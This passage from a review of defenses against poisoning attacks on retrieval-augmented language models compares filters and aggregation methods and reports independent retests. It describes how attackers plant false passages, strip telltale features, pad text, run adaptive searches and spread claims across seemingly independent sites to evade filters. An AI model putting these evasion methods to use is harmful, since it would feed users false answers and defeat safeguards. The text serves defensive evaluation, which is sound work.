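AstuteRAG has the model write down relevant information from its training, combine it with the retrieved passages while tracking the source of each claim, and answer from the most reliable group of consistent claims. (TrustRAG's second stage, described among the filters, works similarly.) AstuteRAG's results vary widely between tests. With Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, Quan and colleagues measured 68% clean accuracy and 17% attack success under PoisonedRAG. With DeepSeek on RealtimeQA, Chen and colleagues measured 35% clean accuracy, compared with 75% for ordinary RAG. RealtimeQA's questions concern recent news, so what the model learned in training may be wrong or missing.

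Block-sparse attention limits how retrieved passages influence each other inside the model. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier words to interpret later ones, so the words of one passage can normally affect how the model represents the next. Block-sparse attention cuts the connections between passages but lets the answer draw on all of them. A fake correction in one passage then can't change how the model represents the honest passages. It can still affect the answer, and nothing limits how much weight it gets when the model writes that answer, so separating the passages doesn't by itself provide a certificate of robustness.

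### Questions that need two passages

To answer "Where was the head of OpenAI born?", a system may need one passage that names Altman and another that gives his birthplace. A model that reads each passage separately should reply "I don't know" both times. A planted passage that states a false birthplace for the head of OpenAI would then be the only one to give an answer. RobustRAG's threshold falls when few passages give an answer, so the false birthplace could pass it.

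The tests by Quan and colleagues are consistent with this. On HotpotQA, which contains many such questions, RobustRAG lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points, compared with 6 to 11 on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG still succeeded 23% to 34% of the time on HotpotQA with a single planted passage. ReliabilityRAG and RADAR also discard passages that give no answer on their own, so they may lose the same information.

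Xiang and colleagues leave these questions to future work and suggest splitting each into simpler ones. The system could first ask who runs OpenAI and then where Altman was born. Each step would need its own honest majority, and a wrong first answer would lead to a wrong second one.

### Are planted passages a minority?

Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top web results, which is plausible for a well-covered question. But PoisonedRAG filled nearly all of the top five places in a laboratory corpus, and every method in this section would favor the false answer there. Retrieving more passages increases the number an attacker must plant only in proportion. Five planted passages are enough to end RobustRAG's guarantee when k is 10, and ten are enough when k is 20. A language model can write that many in seconds.

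These methods count each passage separately, even when several come from the same author. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, for example, spread its claims across several sites that looked independent. If six such pages and four independent ones reach the top ten, the false claim wins by six votes to four, although all six pages come from one source.

Honest publishers create false majorities too. News sites republish agency reports, and other sites copy them, so an error in one report may appear in several retrieved passages. The votes then measure how widely a claim has spread, which is weak evidence of its truth when all the copies come from one report.

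### Counting and trusting sources

An operator could give each source one vote instead of each passage. In the example above, the false claim would lose four votes to one. This requires knowing who owns each site. If the system treats every web domain as a separate source, the attacker can keep all six votes for the price of registering a few domains. A limit per source should work better in a company's archive, where the operator knows who submitted each document, than on the open web.

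Provenance checks record where a document came from and may use a digital signature to show that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature confirms who published a text but not whether it is true. The best evidence for provenance checks is the building-regulations test, in which lowering the rank of documents from outside an official list stopped most attacks, but that test had a clear authority to consult.

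Trust scores extend this idea to sources that aren't on any official list. Shen and colleagues describe RA-RAG, which estimates each source's reliability in advance and weights its vote accordingly, but they note that nobody has shown that it resists attacks. CrAM scores each passage's credibility and reduces the model's attention to doubtful ones. When Quan and colleagues tested it on three models and three question sets, the PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded 19% to 57% of the time. Compared with no defense, the change in the attack's success rate ranged from a drop of 31 percentage points to a rise of 4.

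Shen and colleagues use search rank as an existing trust signal, arguing that decades of work against search spam make it hard to manipulate. With 50 passages and GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, their rank-weighted version had 68.6% accuracy both without an attack and with the attack ranked last, but accuracy fell to 60.8% when the attack was ranked first.

In a private store, rank reflects only similarity to the question, so it is much weaker evidence that a passage is trustworthy. Five planted passages at the top of 50 are 10% of the total but receive about 41% of the weight in Shen and colleagues' scheme. A pair sampled by weight has a 0.59², or about 35%, chance of containing no planted passage, so most sampled answers would use at least one.

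## Independent retests and adaptive attacks on the defenses

Most filter developers test their filters on planted text from PoisonedRAG. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found that this text has a feature that makes it unusually easy to catch.

### The question in front of every planted passage

PoisonedRAG's published code begins every passage it plants with the exact target question. This makes the passages easier to filter out, because genuine passages rarely contain the question word for word.

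Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses. At least eight used planted passages that began with the target question. Five more left out the question but had a different giveaway, such as a false claim repeated up to ten times, or planted passages that were all longer than the honest ones. Two built their passages in other ways, and it is unclear from the published material what the remaining six used. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate for the threshold they used.

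Kumar and Sahaym measured how much the copied question matters by running each filter twice on the Natural Questions passages that Zou and colleagues released, once with the question and once without it. They changed nothing else. Without the question, 93% of the passages still reached the top ten for their target question in a corpus of 24,295 documents.

One of the filters was RAGDefender, introduced in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025). It groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes those closest together.

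| Filter | Planted passages missed, question in front | Planted passages missed, question removed | Honest passages wrongly removed (with / without the question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% / 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% / 11.7% |
| Perplexity threshold | 100% | 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| A check for the question's words, and nothing else | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% / 2.3% |

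The check in the last row isn't a serious defense, but it beat every other filter in the table when the passages contained the question. A near-perfect score on such passages is therefore no evidence that a filter can detect anything else.

RAGuard's miss rate quadrupled. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own version of the filter, which missed 19.1% of the passages even with the question in front, while Cheng and colleagues reported 3.8% for the original. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain, but the comparison between the two columns is more reliable because the same version produced both.

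TrustRAG and RAGDefender depended less on whether planted passages began with the question, because they look for groups of similar passages and PoisonedRAG plants such groups. Kumar and Sahaym also ran the published code of both filters on sets of five honest and five planted passages. TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the planted passages when they began with the question and 98.0% when they did not. RAGDefender removed 88% and 83%, respectively.

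A defense can have a high removal rate and still leave the model with no passages to use. In the full Natural Questions corpus, all five retrieved passages were planted for 86 of 100 questions. TrustRAG's first stage removed all five for 84 of them, so the model had to answer from memory.

In the full corpus, leaving out the question cut the average number of planted passages in the top five from 4.8 to 2.4. But the claims often worked without the question in Zou and colleagues' tests, so an attacker can remove RAGuard's main clue and still often succeed.

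### Ranking passages and deciding which to remove

Most filters score each passage and remove those above a threshold. AUROC measures only how reliably planted passages score higher than honest ones. If a filter gives every planted passage a score of 0.4 and every honest one 0.1, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it removes nothing.

Kumar and Sahaym showed that this can happen in practice, using a scorer they trained to recognize planted passages. They tested it on a medical corpus, where the planted passages were typically about 42 words long, much shorter than the legitimate ones. They then padded the planted passages to a normal length with shuffled words from legitimate documents. The padding was meaningless and left the false claim unchanged.

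| Planted medical passages | AUROC | Missed at the threshold in use | Missed at a threshold that wrongly removes 5% of honest passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Padded | 0.95 | 98.6% | 32.1% |
| Padded, with the question removed | About 0.5 | 100% | About 96% |

In the second row, the filter let almost everything through despite an AUROC of 0.95. The scorer had learned to treat short passages as suspicious, so padding lowered the planted passages' scores below the threshold without changing the ranking much. A new threshold would catch about two-thirds of the planted passages but would also reject some honest ones. In the third row, no threshold helps because the ranking is no better than chance. However, only 18% of those passages were still retrieved, so that version is a weak attack on medical questions.

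The perplexity filter and RAGuard caught every passage padded with shuffled words, which are gibberish. A real attacker would pad with ordinary sentences instead. When Kumar and Sahaym did that, the perplexity filter missed 36% of the planted passages, RAGuard missed 52%, TrustRAG's first stage missed 78%, and their own scorer missed 98%. Retrieval still returned 84% of the passages padded this way.

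They also propose two numbers that anyone can calculate before running a filter: the share of planted passages that contain the target question, and the share whose length falls within the normal range for the corpus. Extreme values suggest that a test may be too easy. This is a rough indicator based on four corpora. Its direction was wrong for 40 of 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defense, so it can't predict how well a particular filter will work.

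The tests had other limits. Each corpus had only 40 evaluation questions and between 21,000 and 34,000 documents, and all the tests used the same retriever. Kumar and Sahaym generated the planted text from templates in three of the four corpora. They wrote their own versions of most of the filters, and in an earlier draft, a mistake in one made it block most legitimate documents. They do not propose a defense.

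### What the defended system answers

Miss rates measure how well a defense catches poisoned passages, but not how it affects the answers users see. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compare four answers to each question, using the clean and the poisoned corpus, each with and without the defense. The question, target answer and model stay the same, so any difference between the answers comes from the poisoning or the defense.

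They tested 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, mainly with Llama 3 8B and five retrieved passages. These are the numbers of HotpotQA replies that contained the attacker's target answer, with one planted passage per question:

| Corpus | No defense | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

The two 60s include different questions. TrustRAG removed the target answer from 20 replies and added it to 20 others. If P is the share of questions on which a defense prevents the target answer and J the share on which it introduces it, the net benefit is

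N = P − J

which is 0 here. Dahal and Xiong argue that the usual attack success rate hides the introduced answers. That is true of a count of prevented attacks, but a comparison of success rates before and after the defense already gives the net result, 60% both times. What it does hide is that 40 replies changed.

Another common summary compares how much poisoning raises the rate of target answers with and without the defense. The increase is 60 − 17 = 43 points without TrustRAG and 60 − 29 = 31 points with it, an apparent improvement of 12 points. The entire difference arises because TrustRAG produces more target answers on the clean corpus.

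### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

These counts use string matching, as PoisonedRAG's original tests did, so a reply that names the false answer in order to reject it counts as a successful attack. The problem is larger for TrustRAG, which makes the model compare conflicting claims. Its typical reply to ordinary questions was about 170 words long.

Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of replies in which the target answer had appeared or disappeared. Sixteen of the 20 prevented attacks were genuine, but only six of the 20 introduced attacks were. In the other 14, the reply mentioned the target answer while questioning or rejecting it.

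They then used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each reply endorsed the target answer. Their comparison also included the keyword version of RobustRAG and a simple prompt telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. All figures are out of 100 replies.

| Question set | Defense | Contains the target answer, one planted passage | Endorses it, one planted passage | Endorses it, five planted passages |
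|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 60 | 35 | 77 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 60 | 34 | 58 |
| | Warning prompt | 72 | 61 | 76 |
| | TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 9 |
| Natural Questions | None | 64 | 42 | 59 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 42 | 20 | 47 |
| | Warning prompt | 70 | 55 | 65 |
| | TrustRAG | 46 | 7 | 2 |

When replies are scored by string matching, TrustRAG appears useless on HotpotQA and slightly worse than RobustRAG on Natural Questions, but under the judge's scoring it is clearly the best of the three on both datasets. The judge gave no definite verdict on 9 of the undefended HotpotQA replies and 10 of TrustRAG's. Counting all of these as endorsements would still give 44 for the undefended system and 21 for TrustRAG. The judge and human readers agreed on 64 of the 69 replies for which both gave a definite verdict on endorsement.

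RobustRAG did not help on HotpotQA questions with one planted passage, which fits its weakness on questions that need facts from several passages. With five planted passages among the five retrieved, it has no majority of clean passages, so its poor results are expected. The warning made results worse with one planted passage. But Dai and colleagues found that a prompt asking GPT-4o mini to check passages against its own knowledge roughly halved PoisonedRAG's success, so the effect of such instructions seems to depend on the wording and the model.

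How much TrustRAG harms ordinary use remains unclear. With a clean corpus, the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions and 139 of 200 from Natural Questions. Other tests suggest the harm is substantial. Cheng and colleagues, who were comparing TrustRAG with their own filter, found that TrustRAG removed 21% to 47% of legitimate passages without an attack, depending on the question set, and 55% to 69% under PoisonedRAG. Kumar and Sahaym measured a much lower rate, 12%, using the published code on sets of ten passages, so the rate evidently depends on the setup.

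Dahal and Xiong adapted parts of each defense to a common system, so their results don't exactly reproduce the originals. An early version of their software saved only the first line of RobustRAG's replies, which made its HotpotQA count 23 instead of 60. They corrected the error, but a scoring detail like this can easily make a defense look effective.

### One planted passage or five

Some detectors use only the retrieval scores. They raise an alarm if one passage scores far above the others or if the scores are unusually spread out, and the system then declines to answer. Dahal and Xiong set the thresholds so that about 1% of clean questions would trigger an alarm. With one planted passage per question, both kinds of detector stopped 59 of the 60 HotpotQA replies that contained the attacker's target answer. With five, they stopped none of 96. On Natural Questions, they stopped about half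 with one passage and 1 of 92 with five.

When all five retrieved passages are planted, their scores are similar, so none stands out. TrustRAG's first stage has the opposite weakness and does little against a single planted passage. Testing with a fixed number of planted passages can therefore make either kind of defense look much better than it is.

### Weak and strong adaptive attacks

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the planted text to get past it. Rewording the text is a weak test because the new wording may keep the feature that the filter detects. In a strong test, the attacker searches for text that the filter accepts, then checks that retrieval still returns it and that it still carries the false claim.

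Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard on passages rewritten by GPT-4 and by people, which they describe as strong adaptive attacks. But GPT-4's instructions included nothing about the features that RAGuard measures. On MS-MARCO, RAGuard missed 7.6% of ordinary PoisonedRAG passages, 6.7% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.8% of the human rewrites. Because RAGuard caught the rewrites more often than the ordinary passages, they don't test its limits.

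*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* tests RAGDefender against attacks designed to evade it. The attacker makes the planted passages less similar to one another, since RAGDefender looks for similarity, and also swaps synonyms and varies the sentence structure. The paper reports that RAGDefender resisted substantially better than other defenses. In one test on Natural Questions, with ten planted passages for every genuine one, the attack succeeded on 18% of questions, compared with 99% without a defense. Rewording is still a limited way to search for weaknesses, because it doesn't use the filter's response to improve the next attempt.

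*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) tested adaptive attacks on AV Filter, which judges passages by how the answering model distributes its attention over them. The researchers used a computer search to repeatedly revise PoisonedRAG passages to get past the filter. The attacks succeeded on 22% of questions on average and on 35% in the worst case. Existing attacks had succeeded less often against AV Filter but more often against an undefended system. The test used only 20 questions per dataset, so one question changes a dataset's success rate by five percentage points. The researchers also favored questions on which earlier attacks had worked, which probably makes the rates too high for typical questions. They note that the search is slow. This would deter someone who wants to poison thousands of answers more than someone who wants to poison one.

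Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own scorer in a similar way. Their attacker could query the filter up to 500 times per passage, learning only whether it accepted the passage. This got 97.7% of the planted passages through, so they don't recommend the scorer, although it had looked nearly perfect on the original text. The protection that Nie and colleagues saw from chunking and reranking also failed once the attacker planned for it.

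### Fluent text and perplexity

Perplexity filters catch strings of unrelated words such as those HotFlip produces, but the filter in the first table missed every PoisonedRAG passage, with or without the question.

Attackers can keep the ranking advantage of HotFlip's search and avoid its gibberish by making the search optimize for fluency as well as ranking. Kumar and Sahaym cite *Adversarial Decoding*, by Collin Zhang, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov, which generates readable documents that serve an attacker's goal. They state that it evades perplexity filters outright.

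### Attacks on aggregation

Aggregation methods such as RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG combine separate replies instead of inspecting the wording of passages, so an attacker gains little by making planted text more fluent. The attacker can instead plant more passages, get them ranked higher or mislead the component that compares the replies.

Shen and colleagues tested ReliabilityRAG against larger numbers of planted passages. With 50 retrieved passages on Natural Questions, its accuracy held up reasonably well until the attacker controlled 40% of them, while RobustRAG's fell much faster. But the planted passages were always the lowest-ranked ones, which this version of the method weights least. The bottom 20 of 50 passages together carry about 3.7% of the total weight, while the top passage alone carries about 10%. The test therefore gives little evidence about how the method handles planted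 passages that rank near the top.

The method also depends on a classifier that detects contradictions between replies. With 16 honest and four planted passages, the proof still holds if the classifier misses up to about 25% of the contradictions between honest and planted replies, provided it wrongly reports fewer than 1.6% of honest pairs as contradictory. Shen and colleagues' classifier gives the right label for 70.2% of examples in a benchmark of deliberately difficult cases. This isn't a miss rate, but it suggests that an attacker who wrote passages to confuse the classifier could push its miss rate above the limit.

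Kumar and Sahaym's version of this contradiction check missed 94% of PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions and removed 46% of the honest ones. They used a small substitute classifier and planted five passages per question among ten candidates, which left no honest majority. The result therefore confirms that the method needs one and doesn't contradict the proof.

RobustRAG's certificates cover adaptive attacks that plant up to a stated number of passages, so an attacker would have to plant more or target a question that has no certificate.

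### What a defense evaluation has to report

A credible evaluation needs to include:

- **The planted text as inserted.** At least one test should leave out the copied question, and another should match the length of honest passages. Both should report how many passages are still retrieved, since a passage that no longer ranks hasn't evaded anything.
- **Errors at the threshold in use.** This means the share of planted passages missed and the share of honest passages wrongly removed. AUROC alone is not enough.
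- **Answers to the same questions in all four conditions.** The count should separate endorsing the false answer from mentioning it, and report refusals and undecided cases.
- **Different numbers of planted passages,** from one to a majority of those retrieved.
- **An attack optimized against the defense,** with a statement of what the attacker knows and how many attempts he gets.

No filter discussed here has published results that meet all of these conditions. AV Filter comes closest, since its evaluation reports false-positive rates and includes an optimized attack. But those rates range from 5% to 45%, and the attack was tested on only a few questions.

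Independent tests have confirmed that TrustRAG protects against several similar planted passages, even after the copied question was removed. Its full version also sharply reduced endorsement of the false answer when there was only one planted passage. But padding defeated its first stage, and how much it harms ordinary answers is uncertain and possibly large. RAGuard's detection was no longer near-perfect once the question was removed, and detectors based on retrieval scores fail when planted passages fill the results.

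RobustRAG's certified results still hold, but they cover only about a third of short-answer questions in the tests with one planted passage among ten. The official source list in the building-regulations test also cut attack success substantially, but the adaptive test of the list was inconclusive.
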